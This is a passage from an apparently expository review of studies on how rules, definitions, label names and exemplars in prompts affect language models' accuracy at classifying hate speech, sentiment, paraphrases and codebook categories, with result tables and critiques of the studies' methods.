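Neighbouring rules can also help by accident. The sentence "We found this company" is neutral. When the whole class was withheld, ChatGPT labelled the sentence positive on the grounds that the speaker's sentiment outweighs other people's. When only the matching rule was withheld, ChatGPT misapplied the rule for single neutral words to "this" and correctly labelled the sentence neutral.

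These examples are extreme because the researchers picked the functionalities with the largest changes. The quoted explanations also come from individual prompts that asked for a rationale, while the point differences are averages over many prompts, most of which didn't ask for one.

### Which rules helped and which hurt

The five functionalities that gained most from the rules concerned neutral sentiment, the order of items in a comparison, and irrelevant preambles. The five that lost most concerned negation, antonyms and coreference (working out who or what a pronoun refers to).

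Some rules help by supplying the convention the test suite uses. In one example with an irrelevant preamble, two people ask whether it is normal for animals to eat bananas, one after mentioning a pet rat and the other after mentioning a pet squirrel. Whether these count as the same question is partly a matter of convention. Zephyr answered wrongly without the rules and correctly with them, even though another rule in the list is that questions about different animals have different meanings. Pass rates on cases with irrelevant preambles rose by 35 points.

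A rule about negation or pronouns, on the other hand, describes what a competent reader already does. Telling a model that "he" and "she" differ in meaning adds little if the model can already follow pronouns, and probably doesn't teach it to follow them if it can't. The rule also gives the model another sentence to misapply. This explanation fits the pattern, and Luz de Araujo and Roth make a similar observation, but they didn't test it by writing both kinds of rule for the same cases.

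They also looked for ordinary texts that ChatGPT consistently got right without rules and wrong with them. The errors generally came from rules that didn't apply. One film review, whose correct label was positive, called its subject "this comedy about mild culture clashing". ChatGPT classed all the words as neutral and answered "neutral", which is never a correct label for these reviews. This may partly explain why ChatGPT's sentiment score fell.

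Other rules are circular. ChatGPT cited the rule that paraphrases preserve meaning to conclude that starting a stock market is the same as starting to invest in stocks. The rule is true, but it doesn't help with the task of deciding whether two questions are paraphrases.

The hate-speech rules have a similar gap. Many of them depend on whether the target is a "protected group", but none defines the term. ChatGPT labelled one crude tweet hateful after classifying "auntie" as a protected group.

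### Reading forty explanations

To see how common such mistakes were, the researchers drew ten test cases at random from each of the four suites and checked ChatGPT's explanations. They judged 21 of the 40 to be correct. Ten of the other 19 relied on rules that didn't fit the text, which the researchers call hallucinations. One, for example, cited the rule about contractions for a pair of questions that contained none. Five applied a rule with faulty reasoning, and one had both problems. Of the remaining three, one treated a religion as a nationality, one copied the placeholder text from the exemplars, and one never gave a reason.

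Correct explanations always came with the right label, and flawed explanations did 70% of the time. Citing an irrelevant rule was often harmless, and all the wrong labels came from faulty reasoning. In one case, ChatGPT wrongly treated "them" as a slur in "All gay people like them are amazing" and labelled the sentence hateful.

Many suite cases test only how an answer changes after an edit and have no set correct label, so the 70% figure rests on only about ten of the 19 flawed explanations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and the share of explanations that were correct could be from about 38% to 67%. The sample is large enough to show that ChatGPT often misapplied rules, but too small to compare tasks or to estimate how many wrong labels this caused.

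It also can't show how the model classifies when it gives no explanation. ChatGPT's labels nearly always agreed with its explanations, but the model might not have made the same mistakes if asked for a label alone.

A larger check used all the test cases. The researchers scored how well the rules ChatGPT cited matched the rule written for each case, then correlated that score with whether ChatGPT passed the case. ChatGPT cited the right rule more often than chance on every task, but the correlations were weak. For individual cases in the three classification tasks, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.26, which accounts for at most about 7% of the variation in passing.

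Picking the wrong rule, like the token limit, therefore only partly explains the poor results with rationales. But the scoring may hide some of the relationship, because it used F1, which penalises every extra rule. ChatGPT cited 11 rules for one airline tweet, and even if one of them was the right one, its F1 would be only 0.17. It also cited the rule for "perfect" by the wrong number, which would presumably count as a miss although it had applied the right rule.

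### Who writes the rules, and how long they are

The rules ChatGPT wrote were nearly four times as long as the handwritten ones and mostly worked less well. Luz de Araujo and Roth graded each ChatGPT rule from A (describes its functionality well) to D (invalid), and considered most of them correct or acceptable. ChatGPT tended to have lower pass rates on functionalities whose rules were graded C or D. How well it handled a functionality was a poor guide to whether it could write a good rule for it.

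Functionalities with B-grade rules did slightly better than those with A-grade rules. A typical B-grade rule was accurate but too specific. The researchers suggest that being too specific did no harm because ChatGPT wrote its rules from sample cases that closely resembled the test cases. On real text, where the wording varies much more, a narrow rule would probably be less useful.

Some of the grades also look too high. ChatGPT's rule for counterspeech that quotes hate speech received a B, even though it covered only posts that condemn hate speech without containing any, which excludes the cases it was written for.

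The handwritten and machine-written lists differ in length as well as quality. Prompts with exemplars averaged 1,038 tokens with handwritten rules and 2,496 with ChatGPT's. Overall, prompt length had almost no correlation with performance. Within individual datasets and suites, Kendall's tau ranged from −0.09 for film reviews to 0.18 for Wikipedia passages, so longer prompts did slightly better on reading comprehension.

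The near-zero overall figure doesn't show that length is harmless, because the longer prompts also contained more information. If the information helped and the length hurt, the two effects could cancel out. To separate them, Luz de Araujo and Roth would have had to pad a short prompt with irrelevant text to the length of the prompt with rules, which they didn't do.

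## Experiments that add a definition or split it into questions, mostly on hate speech

Most people who want a language model to flag hate speech give it a definition of a few sentences, rather than a long list of rules like the 29 that Luz de Araujo and Roth wrote. In the most careful test so far, adding a definition hurt classification as often as it helped. If models followed definitions reliably, a platform could change its moderation policy by editing one paragraph.

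### The same texts with and without a definition

*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested seven models on the same texts with and without a definition of hate speech in the prompt. The texts came from four datasets: HateCheck, HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) and Dynamic. HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and from Gab, a lightly moderated network, and MHS contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Annotators wrote the Dynamic texts to fool hate-speech classifiers. The test sets range from 1,924 to 4,120 texts.

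Each dataset has its own definition. For example, Dynamic's definition excludes attacks on people for being male, white or heterosexual, while the MHS definition covers hostility based on any innate characteristic. HateXplain's instructions were never published, so Paschalides and his co-authors used the definition from Davidson and colleagues, whose three labels HateXplain uses. The plain prompt contained only the task and the two label names. The other version added a definition and a description of each label, which explained, for example, that "non-hate" can include offensive language. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the definition and the label descriptions.

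Six of the seven models are "structured decision models". These take a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and return a score for each answer instead of writing a reply. Some are purpose-built, like Jev, a commercial service of undisclosed size. Others are ordinary language models used through an interface called SemIf, which reads the probability of each answer letter. The seventh, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters, and its developers trained it to label text by whatever policy the prompt contains.

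The table gives the change in macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the prompt includes the definition.

| Change in macro-F1 | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.5 | −2.7 | +3.9 | +0.1 |
| Laya | −4.4 | +1.1 | +2.7 | −2.8 |
| Decider (2B) | +3.3 | −1.0 | −4.7 | +5.8 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-2B | +0.7 | −1.2 | +19.7 | +1.5 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-4B | −7.2 | +4.1 | +10.3 | −0.8 |
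| Bespoke-Nimble (9B) | +5.3 | +3.3 | −1.4 | −3.7 |
| CoPE (9B) | −2.3 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −2.1 |

To test which of these changes were real, Paschalides and colleagues randomly resampled each test set 10,000 times and calculated an interval of plausible values for each change. They widened the intervals because a few of the 28 comparisons would look significant by chance. Eight comparisons showed clear gains, eight showed clear losses and 12 were inconclusive. CoPE, the only model trained to follow supplied policies, did worse with the definition on all four datasets, and clearly worse on three.

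The definition changed more labels than the small net changes suggest. Depending on the model and dataset, it changed between 2.8% and 28% of a decision model's labels. On Dynamic, it changed 21% of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's labels, 7% from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. It changed 19% of the 2-billion-parameter model's labels, again more often for the worse. The smaller model's accuracy fell by about three points, but its macro-F1 rose slightly.

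Oddly, the two largest gains are on HateXplain, the dataset with the borrowed definition. In early runs, the researchers also tried a generic definition of their own, which no dataset's annotators had used. It improved the two Qwen models' results on HateXplain by 23.6 and 11.0 points, slightly more than the borrowed definition did. The benefit on HateXplain probably came more from a general hint in both definitions, that offensive language alone isn't hate speech, than from any particular criteria.

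Definitions were more useful for finer labels. They roughly doubled Jev's scores on tasks that asked for the form of abuse, such as "animosity" or "derogation", or whether the abuse was aimed at a whole group or at one member. They made no difference when the task was to name the targeted group, where labels like "women" and "Muslims" are clear without definitions. Similarly, in the rule experiments, the largest gains often came from rules that supplied a convention the model couldn't have inferred.

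The study compared results with and without the definition only for the decision models and CoPE. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, always received the definition, so the study can't show whether a definition helps the strongest models it used.

### Splitting the definition into questions

A definition usually combines several conditions. Under the MHS definition, a comment is hateful only if it targets someone for an innate characteristic and conveys hostility. Paschalides and colleagues turned each condition into a separate question and combined the answers with a fixed rule. For three of the datasets, the rule requires both answers to be yes. Dynamic needs three questions, because its definition also requires intent and counts support for hateful organisations even when the text names no victim.

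They compared this with asking directly whether the text was hate speech. Both prompts contained the definition, the combining rule and the list of questions, and differed only in which decision the model had to make. The ten models in this comparison did include Luna and Sol, along with an older classifier called BART.

On Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain, splitting the definition into questions clearly improved 6 of the 30 results and clearly worsened 11. On HateCheck, it improved none of the 10 results and worsened 3. Neither commercial model had a clear gain on any dataset. Luna lost 6.4 points on MHS, and both models lost more than 5 points on HateXplain.

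The two Qwen models are the best evidence here about size, because they belong to the same generation and ran behind the same interface.

| Macro-F1 | 2B, one question | 2B, split | 4B, one question | 4B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 47.9 | 53.4 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| MHS | 22.0 | 57.8 | 71.9 | 68.1 |
| HateXplain | 41.6 | 45.6 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| HateCheck | 48.3 | 41.1 | 78.2 | 75.4 |

On MHS, splitting the definition into questions raised the smaller model's score by 35.8 points and lowered the larger model's by 3.8. This doesn't show that small models generally need a task broken down, because the smaller model had been flagging almost every comment. Its starting score was 22.0, and flagging every comment would have scored 19.6. Splitting removed 1,255 of its false positives, and in 96% of these the model still labelled the comment abusive but answered no to the question about identity.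 Even with splitting, it scored 14 points below the larger model on the single question. On HateCheck, where its starting score was less extreme, splitting made the smaller model worse.

The gain may also come mostly from labelling fewer texts hateful, rather than from better judgment. Requiring two yeses makes a model less likely to apply the label, which helps any model that applies it too often. A simpler way to get this effect is to keep the single question and raise the score a text needs to count as hateful. Paschalides and colleagues tried this with three of the models, using 200 labelled texts per dataset to choose the cut-off. Splitting the question clearly beat the adjusted cut-off in one of nine comparisons and clearly lost in three. For Jev on Dynamic, the two methods tied at 84.5. The researchers didn't run this check on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a better cut-off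 might have produced its large gain too.

Splitting can also make a model miss more hate speech. If a model answers each of two questions correctly for 90% of hateful posts, and its mistakes are independent, it gets both right for only 81%. In practice, one bad question can make a model miss far more. After splitting, Decider caught 17% of the hateful HateCheck cases, down from 76%. On Dynamic, Laya caught 28% of hateful texts, down from 55%, mostly because it classified hateful texts as unintentional.

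In *xList-Hate* (2026), a model answers a checklist of questions and a trained decision tree combines the answers. Unlike a fixed rule, the tree can learn to rely less on questions the model answers badly. But training it requires labelled data, and one attraction of prompting is that it needs none. The best reason to split a definition into questions may be that a human reviewer can see which condition a post failed.

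### Which parts of a definition matter

The effect of a definition could depend on what it contains. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collected 20 definitions from research, social networks, official bodies and chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. Four are basic: the form of communication, the target, the malevolent content, and the link between the attack and a characteristic of the group. The others add detail or new information, such as a list of protected characteristics, possible consequences, a note that hate speech can be implicit, or exceptions.

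They left examples and references to law out of their prompts and merged two elements about consequences, which left 11 elements. From these they built 17 definitions with consistent wording, so that any two definitions differed only in their elements. They tested the definitions on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters). The texts came from HateCheck, Dynamic and MHS, sampled so that 68% of each set was hateful.

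| Macro-F1 | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HateCheck | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dynamic | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MHS | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Mistral-7B, HateCheck | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Dynamic | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MHS | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL, HateCheck | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
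| Flan-T5-XL, Dynamic | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL, MHS | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

The dataset's own definition lowered the score in five of the nine cases. The best of the 17 built definitions beat the plain prompt in six, but this overstates the benefit of definitions, because the researchers chose the best one using the same texts they scored it on. With 17 definitions to choose from, one will often beat the plain prompt by chance.

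Flan-T5-XL, the smallest of the three models, was the only one that gained on every dataset. It also had the lowest starting score on HateCheck and MHS. The three models come from different families, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. Flan-T5-XL's answers were also unstable. Melis and colleagues ran each prompt three times with some randomness in the output. With the plain prompt, Flan-T5-XL gave the same label all three times for only 58% of the Dynamic texts and 70% of the HateCheck cases, so many individual labels would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

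Adding a definition mostly strengthened each model's existing tendency. Llama-3 tended to flag harmless texts, and with a definition it flagged more of them but missed less hate speech. Mistral tended to miss hate speech, and a definition reduced its false alarms, which were already the smaller problem.

Particular elements could have the opposite effect. Mistral flagged more texts and gained about 6 points on Dynamic when the prompt added the list of characteristics, the consequences and the sentence on implicit hate. Melis and colleagues also grouped HateCheck's categories into classes, including harmless texts that look hateful and hate speech phrased indirectly. Adding a sentence on exceptions, which said that attacks on someone's personality or opinions aren't hate speech, reduced Mistral's error rate on the harmless texts from 34.8% to 23.3% but raised it on indirect hate speech from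 18.8% to 27.1%. Adding the sentence on implicit hate instead lowered both error rates, to 28.4% and 15.7%.

The sentence on implicit hate helped one model on both kinds of text, but its effect on Llama-3 was mixed. It nearly eliminated errors on indirect hate speech, which were already rare, but raised errors on misleading harmless texts to 67.2%, from 47.6% with no definition. A moderator can't judge whether such a sentence will help without knowing whether the model already tends to label too much or too little text as hateful.

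The wording of a definition also matters. Melis and colleagues describe the official MHS definition as having exactly the same elements as their own basic definition, yet Llama-3 scored 74.2 on MHS with one and 70.7 with the other. That difference is as large as many of the effects in the table.

All three models did worst on counterspeech that quotes hate speech. Llama-3 wrongly flagged 94% of these cases, averaged over the definitions. Such problems are largely gone in later models. In experiments by Paschalides and colleagues, Luna and Sol both scored above 97 on HateCheck with a definition in the prompt.

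### How many errors a definition corrects

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, examined how a model's mistakes change when the prompt gets longer. They tested nine models on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic text, including the Davidson tweets. The plain prompt named only the task. Other prompts added the dataset's definition, four examples, or both, and some added a definition from a different dataset.

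They measure the rescue rate, which is the share of a model's original errors that the longer prompt corrects, and the corruption rate, which is the share of its originally correct answers that the longer prompt makes wrong. With only two labels, choosing every answer again at random would correct half of all errors, so a rescue rate means little without the corruption rate.

| | Parameters | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy with definition | Rescue rate, all additions |
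|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7B | 80.5% | 81.3% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 76.7% | 80.1% | 37.5% |
| Mistral-Small | 24B | 78.0% | 81.0% | 44.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B | 81.0% | 82.7% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 79.8% | 82.1% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | 80.5% | 82.3% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 72B | 83.3% | 82.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 81.3% | 83.0% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | undisclosed | 81.6% | 83.3% | 35.7% |

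The overall rescue rate of 34.8% pools every kind of addition, including definitions from the wrong dataset. The rate for the correct definition alone can be estimated from other published figures. Adding that definition changed 11.3% of labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Every change in a two-label task is either a correction or a new error, so about 6.5 texts in 100 went from wrong to right and 4.8 went from right to wrong. This gives a rescue rate of about 33% and a corruption rate of about 6%. Because correct answers were initially about four times as common as errors, the new errors cancelled most of the benefit.

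The published corruption rates cover only the mismatched definitions and range from 2.2% to 21.0%. Mistral-Small had both the highest rescue rate in the table and the highest single corruption rate.

Eight of the nine models became more accurate with the right definition, which seems to conflict with the even split between gains and losses that Paschalides and colleagues found. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Few of the Davidson tweets are hateful, and only 9.6% of one set of forum comments are toxic, so a definition that makes a model more cautious about applying those labels will usually raise accuracy there. Casanova and colleagues also report AUC, which measures how well a model's confidence ranks positive cases above negative ones, whatever the cut-off. Average AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.864 with the definition. Most of that fall comes from Mistral-7B, and AUC barely changed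 in the other eight models. This suggests that the definition mainly changed how readily the models labelled text toxic and did little to help them distinguish toxic text from non-toxic text.

#### Confident errors and familiar definitions

The researchers asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The longer prompts corrected 51.8% of errors with scores between 60 and 70, about the same share as a coin toss would, but only 20.8% of errors with scores above 90.

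Prompting the models repeatedly did no better. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models examples, then the definition, and then a request to reconsider, while showing them their earlier answers. After the three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of their errors and 8.5% of the errors they had made confidently. Seeing their earlier answers may have made the models more likely to keep them.

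Casanova and colleagues tested whether a model's prior, meaning what it already takes a label to mean, explains some of this. They asked each model to describe the concept in its own words, then measured how similar the description was to the dataset's definition, using software that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. Within each dataset, models whose descriptions were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.41 across 54 pairs of model and dataset, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.62. It stayed positive when the prompt contained the definition, so supplying the definition did not remove the advantage of models whose own descriptions were closer to it. Higher scores on measures of whether a model had memorised the texts did not go with higher accuracy.

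The correlation is moderate, and it may arise because better models both describe toxicity more precisely and classify it more accurately. Asking a model for its own definition is still an easy check, because it requires no labelled data.

#### Size

Rescue rates show no steady trend with size. Within the Llama-3.1 family, the 8-billion-parameter model corrected 37.5% of its errors and the 70-billion one 31.3%, but the larger model did slightly better once the researchers adjusted for confidence and type of text. The larger model lost accuracy when the definition came from the wrong dataset, while the smaller one didn't, which suggests that the larger model was following definitions more closely.

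The gain from the right definition correlates more closely with a model's starting accuracy than with its size. The two models with the lowest starting accuracy gained 3.4 and 3.0 points, and the one with the highest lost 1.1. Chance exaggerates this pattern, because a model that scored low by chance with the plain prompt will tend to score higher on a second test. But with 5,000 texts per model, chance probably explains only part of it. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model also fits the pattern, since its largest gains came where its starting scores were very poor.

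Casanova and colleagues also tested the same nine models on detecting irony and on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. A definition raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 68.5%. Six models improved, including GPT-4o-mini by 11 points, but both 70-billion-parameter Llama models and Mistral-7B got worse. Four examples raised the average much more, to 78.8%.

### Rules for pairs of labels that a model confuses

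In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) base their rules on a model's observed errors instead of writing a general definition in advance. They first run the model on labelled training texts and count how often it mistakes each label for another. For each of the most common confusions, a large model explains the individual errors and condenses the explanations into one rule for telling the two labels apart. One rule is to choose "Infants Wear" if a product listing mentions newborns or babies, and "Girls Wear" if it gives an age range such as 2–4 years.

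The tasks' labels cover 100 types of legal clause, 134 academic fields and 351 product categories, so the system shows the model only some of them. It picks ten likely candidates, adds the labels that the model tends to confuse with them, and includes the rules for any confusable pairs in that set.

Gupta and his co-authors tested three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and three with 8 to 20 billion. On product categories, the whole method raised macro-F1 by 11.5 points for the smaller models and 11.1 for the larger ones. But much of the gain came from the added candidate labels, since a model can't choose a label it isn't shown. The next table isolates the effect of the rules by comparing prompts with the same candidates.

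| Macro-F1 | 2–4B, no rules | 2–4B, with rules | 8–20B, no rules | 8–20B, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal clauses | 54.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 59.5 |
| Academic fields | 51.2 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 56.6 |
| Product categories | 67.2 | 71.4 | 72.0 | 75.0 |

The rules added 4.0 to 5.4 points for the three smaller models and 2.4 to 4.7 for the three larger ones. With so few models, which vary by several points, the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Nothing here suggests that the smaller models couldn't use the rules.

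Flan-T5 versions below 3 billion parameters did worse on average with a page of short rules, but newer models of 2 to 4 billion parameters can benefit from far longer instructions. The prompts here contained 28 to 55 rules on average, at about 90 words each. Gupta and colleagues report prompt lengths only for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose prompts ran to between 7,000 and 10,000 tokens. Better models may not be the whole reason for the change, because the type of rule also differs.

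In one comparison, the researchers took the knowledge in the pairwise rules, which distinguish one label from another, and rewrote it as a separate description of each label, similar to a definition. With the 32-billion-parameter model on product categories, these descriptions raised macro-F1 from 74.2 to 74.8, while the pairwise rules raised it to 76.7.

The method's rules come from thousands of labelled texts, so they reflect how annotators used the labels, which a definition in a prompt normally doesn't. Anyone with that much data could also train a classifier. On complete, clean data, RoBERTa, a small trained model, did better than the prompting method on all three tasks, by 5 points on products and 19 on legal clauses. The prompting method's performance fell much less than RoBERTa's when labelled examples were scarce or many labels were wrong.

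No one has tried such rules on hate speech in the same way. The nearest equivalent would be a rule for telling hateful posts from merely offensive ones, a distinction models struggle with on HateXplain. Paschalides and colleagues found that Sol labelled 42% of offensive posts as hate speech even when the prompt described both labels.

### Why a definition may not raise agreement

All these scores measure agreement with a dataset's labels, so a definition can improve a model's judgment and still lower its score if the labels are unreliable. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that reference labels can contain errors or follow conventions that nobody could work out from the written instructions. In its example, independent coders who applied a political-science codebook on credit-claiming reached an alpha of about 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If people following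 the same instructions disagree that much, even a model that understood the instructions perfectly would often miss the reference label.

Annotators can also agree with one another but depart from the definition, as the Davidson workers did with sexist slurs. *DefVerify* (2024) looked for such gaps in six hate-speech datasets by training models on them and testing whether the models recognised what each definition covers. For most of the datasets, the models missed things that the definition states explicitly. The models could be at fault, but a likely reason is that they couldn't learn the definition from the labels.

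On HateXplain's three-way task of separating hateful, offensive and normal posts, a traditional classifier based on word and character counts scored 63.9 after training on the dataset's labels. Sol, given descriptions of the labels, scored 60.4. The traditional classifier had learned how these annotators used the labels, which Sol couldn't learn from the borrowed definition. Its higher score surely doesn't mean that it understands hate speech better than Sol does.

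The remaining possibility is that the model doesn't follow the definition. Definitions clearly have some effect, since they changed up to 28% of labels, and Casanova and colleagues found that models flagged less content with narrow definitions than with broad ones. But a model can react to a definition without applying it. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) found that when researchers swapped the definitions of two labels, models rarely treated the new ones as authoritative.

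HateCheck helps to separate these explanations. Röttger and colleagues wrote its cases to fit their own definition, so bad labels should matter least there. Yet adding that definition to the prompt changed the scores of the seven models in the on/off test by between −3.7 and +5.8 points, with an average slightly below zero. Melis and colleagues found that it lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 8 points. They suspect that Llama-3 had seen HateCheck during training, which would have inflated its score with the plain prompt. That could explain this model's loss, but probably not every model's. Poor labels therefore can't be the only reason definitions fail to help, and at least some of these models must have applied the definition badly.

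## Tests that set definitions, label names and examples against each other

A model that correctly decides whether a post is hate speech may have applied the definition in the prompt, relied on the term's ordinary meaning, or copied the pattern in the examples. All three usually lead to the same answer, so researchers can't tell from accuracy which one the model used. To find out, they make the three conflict and check which one the model's answer matches.

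A codebook (a written set of definitions and coding rules) for news about political violence in Pakistan defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, neither of which is a state force. It defines a violent political demonstration as a crowd that gathers in response to a political event and at some point becomes violent. In one news report, schoolboys demand the release of a detained student and then clash with paramilitary Rangers at a barricade. By these definitions, the event is a violent political demonstration.

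Suppose the researcher swaps the two definitions, so that "riot" is defined by the text about political crowds. A model that follows the definitions should now output "riot". If it still outputs "violent political demonstration", it is using the label's ordinary meaning. Any of the codebook's ten other labels would match neither the swapped definition nor the ordinary meaning. A milder version of the test replaces the names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", which removes the ordinary meaning without contradicting the definition.

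### Exemplars with random or flipped labels

Early experiments of this kind changed the exemplars. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets, including some on paraphrase and hate speech. Each model saw 16 exemplars. Replacing their labels with random ones lowered classification scores by only 2.6 points on average. Using exemplar text from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that exemplars help mainly by showing the set of labels, the kind of text and the layout.

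*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) showed that results varied widely between tasks around this average. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of examples with wrong labels. On one hate-speech dataset, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 80 points lower when all the labels were wrong than when all were correct. Wrong labels reduced accuracy least on tasks where the model barely beat guessing even with correct labels, since it had learned little or nothing from them.

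Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model can learn a new rule, because in a two-label task about half of them are still correct and the rest follow no pattern. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped the labels consistently, so that every positive review among the examples was labelled "negative". They still scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that is normally 80% accurate would score 20% if it followed the flipped examples perfectly and 80% if it ignored them.

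"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" reversed the labels in prompts with 16 examples per label, on six two-label tasks that included SST-2, Quora questions and hate speech. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the original labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had mostly adopted the reversed ones. Google's PaLM gives cleaner evidence about size because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training. The larger versions followed the reversed labels more, and the lowest PaLM score was 31%. Small models also lost more accuracy than large ones when the labels were "foo" and "bar".

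Training mattered as well as size. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to chance, and Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did not fall clearly below chance at any size. But instruction tuning made the smallest version 9.6 points better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar". The tuning seems to have made the models better at learning unfamiliar labels but less likely to override the usual meanings of familiar ones.

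Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with eight examples. MRPC contains sentence pairs from the news, and ETHOS is a hate-speech dataset.

| Accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B | No exemplars | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
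| Paraphrase (Quora) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't override a label's meaning, partly because his "semantic override rate" was zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible in a two-label task, so it would be zero for any model. Accuracy is more informative. On film reviews, it fell to about 47% with flipped exemplars, whereas a complete reversal would have given 7.5%. The flipped exemplars stopped the model from relying on the labels' ordinary meaning but didn't get it to adopt the opposite meaning. On the Quora questions, even flipped exemplars were far better than none, which fits the idea that much of the value of exemplars comes from showing the layout and the kind of text.

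### Definitions attached to the wrong labels

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, applied similar tests to definitions. They prepared the Pakistani codebook and two others, one for protests in the United States and one for policy statements in party manifestos. On the Pakistani codebook, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B could usually find the right label in the prompt when given its definition word for word. But they classified news reports less accurately when the researchers replaced the labels with neutral names, and also when the researchers reassigned the definitions to other labels.

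Another of their tests added an absurd exception to the codebook, saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. To pass, a model has to drop the label when the codebook contains the exception and the document mentions elephants, and keep it otherwise. Both models did poorly. This is harder to excuse than failing on a swap, because the exception doesn't contradict the label's name.

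Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used the same three codebooks for a larger test. They moved every definition to a different label, in ten arrangements, and gave Mistral-7B 1,000 documents per dataset.

| Mistral-7B's answers | US protests (8 labels) | Pakistani violence (12 labels) | Manifestos (49 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the reassigned definition | 10.8% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
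| Kept the original label | 55.8% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Another label | 32.4% | 65.3% | 57.9% |
| No valid label | 1.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% |

Definition adherence was close to chance. Picking a label at random would match the reassigned definition 12.5% of the time on protests, 8.3% on Pakistani violence and 2% on manifestos. The definitions still affected the model's answers. On the Pakistani reports, two-thirds of its answers matched neither the new definition nor the original label. With the codebook intact, its weighted F1 (the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by each label's frequency) was about 0.55, so the rearrangement must have moved many answers away from the original label without moving them to the new one.

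A smaller check with 200 documents and a single arrangement included larger and newer models. Llama-3.3-70B followed the reassigned definitions in 24.5% of cases on protests, 24.5% on Pakistani violence and 0% on manifestos, compared with 28%, 18% and 7% for Llama-3-8B. The larger model kept the original label more often on all three datasets, so this check provides no evidence that larger models are more likely to follow a fully rearranged codebook.

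Llama-3.3-70B did much better when Mishra and colleagues exchanged only two labels. On the Pakistani reports, they exchanged the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism". Scored against the exchanged definitions, Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.553 on the development data, down from 0.707 with the original codebook, while Mistral-7B fell from 0.545 to 0.255. About half of these reports have one of the two labels, and a model that ignored the exchange would get nearly all of that half wrong. Llama-3.3-70B must therefore have followed the new definitions fairly often. The two models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference between them.

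#### Fine-tuning and richer codebooks

Fine-tuning made the models more accurate with the original codebook but mostly didn't make them follow definitions. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on human labels for each dataset and repeated the test. The share of answers that kept the original label rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 points. Definition adherence fell for both models on protests and rose reliably only for Llama on manifestos, by 2 points. This makes sense because the training labels always used the original meanings, so training didn't reward the models for checking whether a label's definition had changed.

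In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap without any training. They had four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, read news reports and classify what one political actor did to another. Compared with label names alone, a codebook with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised macro-F1 from 0.457 to 0.633. But when the researchers moved the names to other definitions, weighted F1 with that codebook was 0.08. Reversing the order of the entries also changed 21% of the answers, although accuracy stayed about the same.

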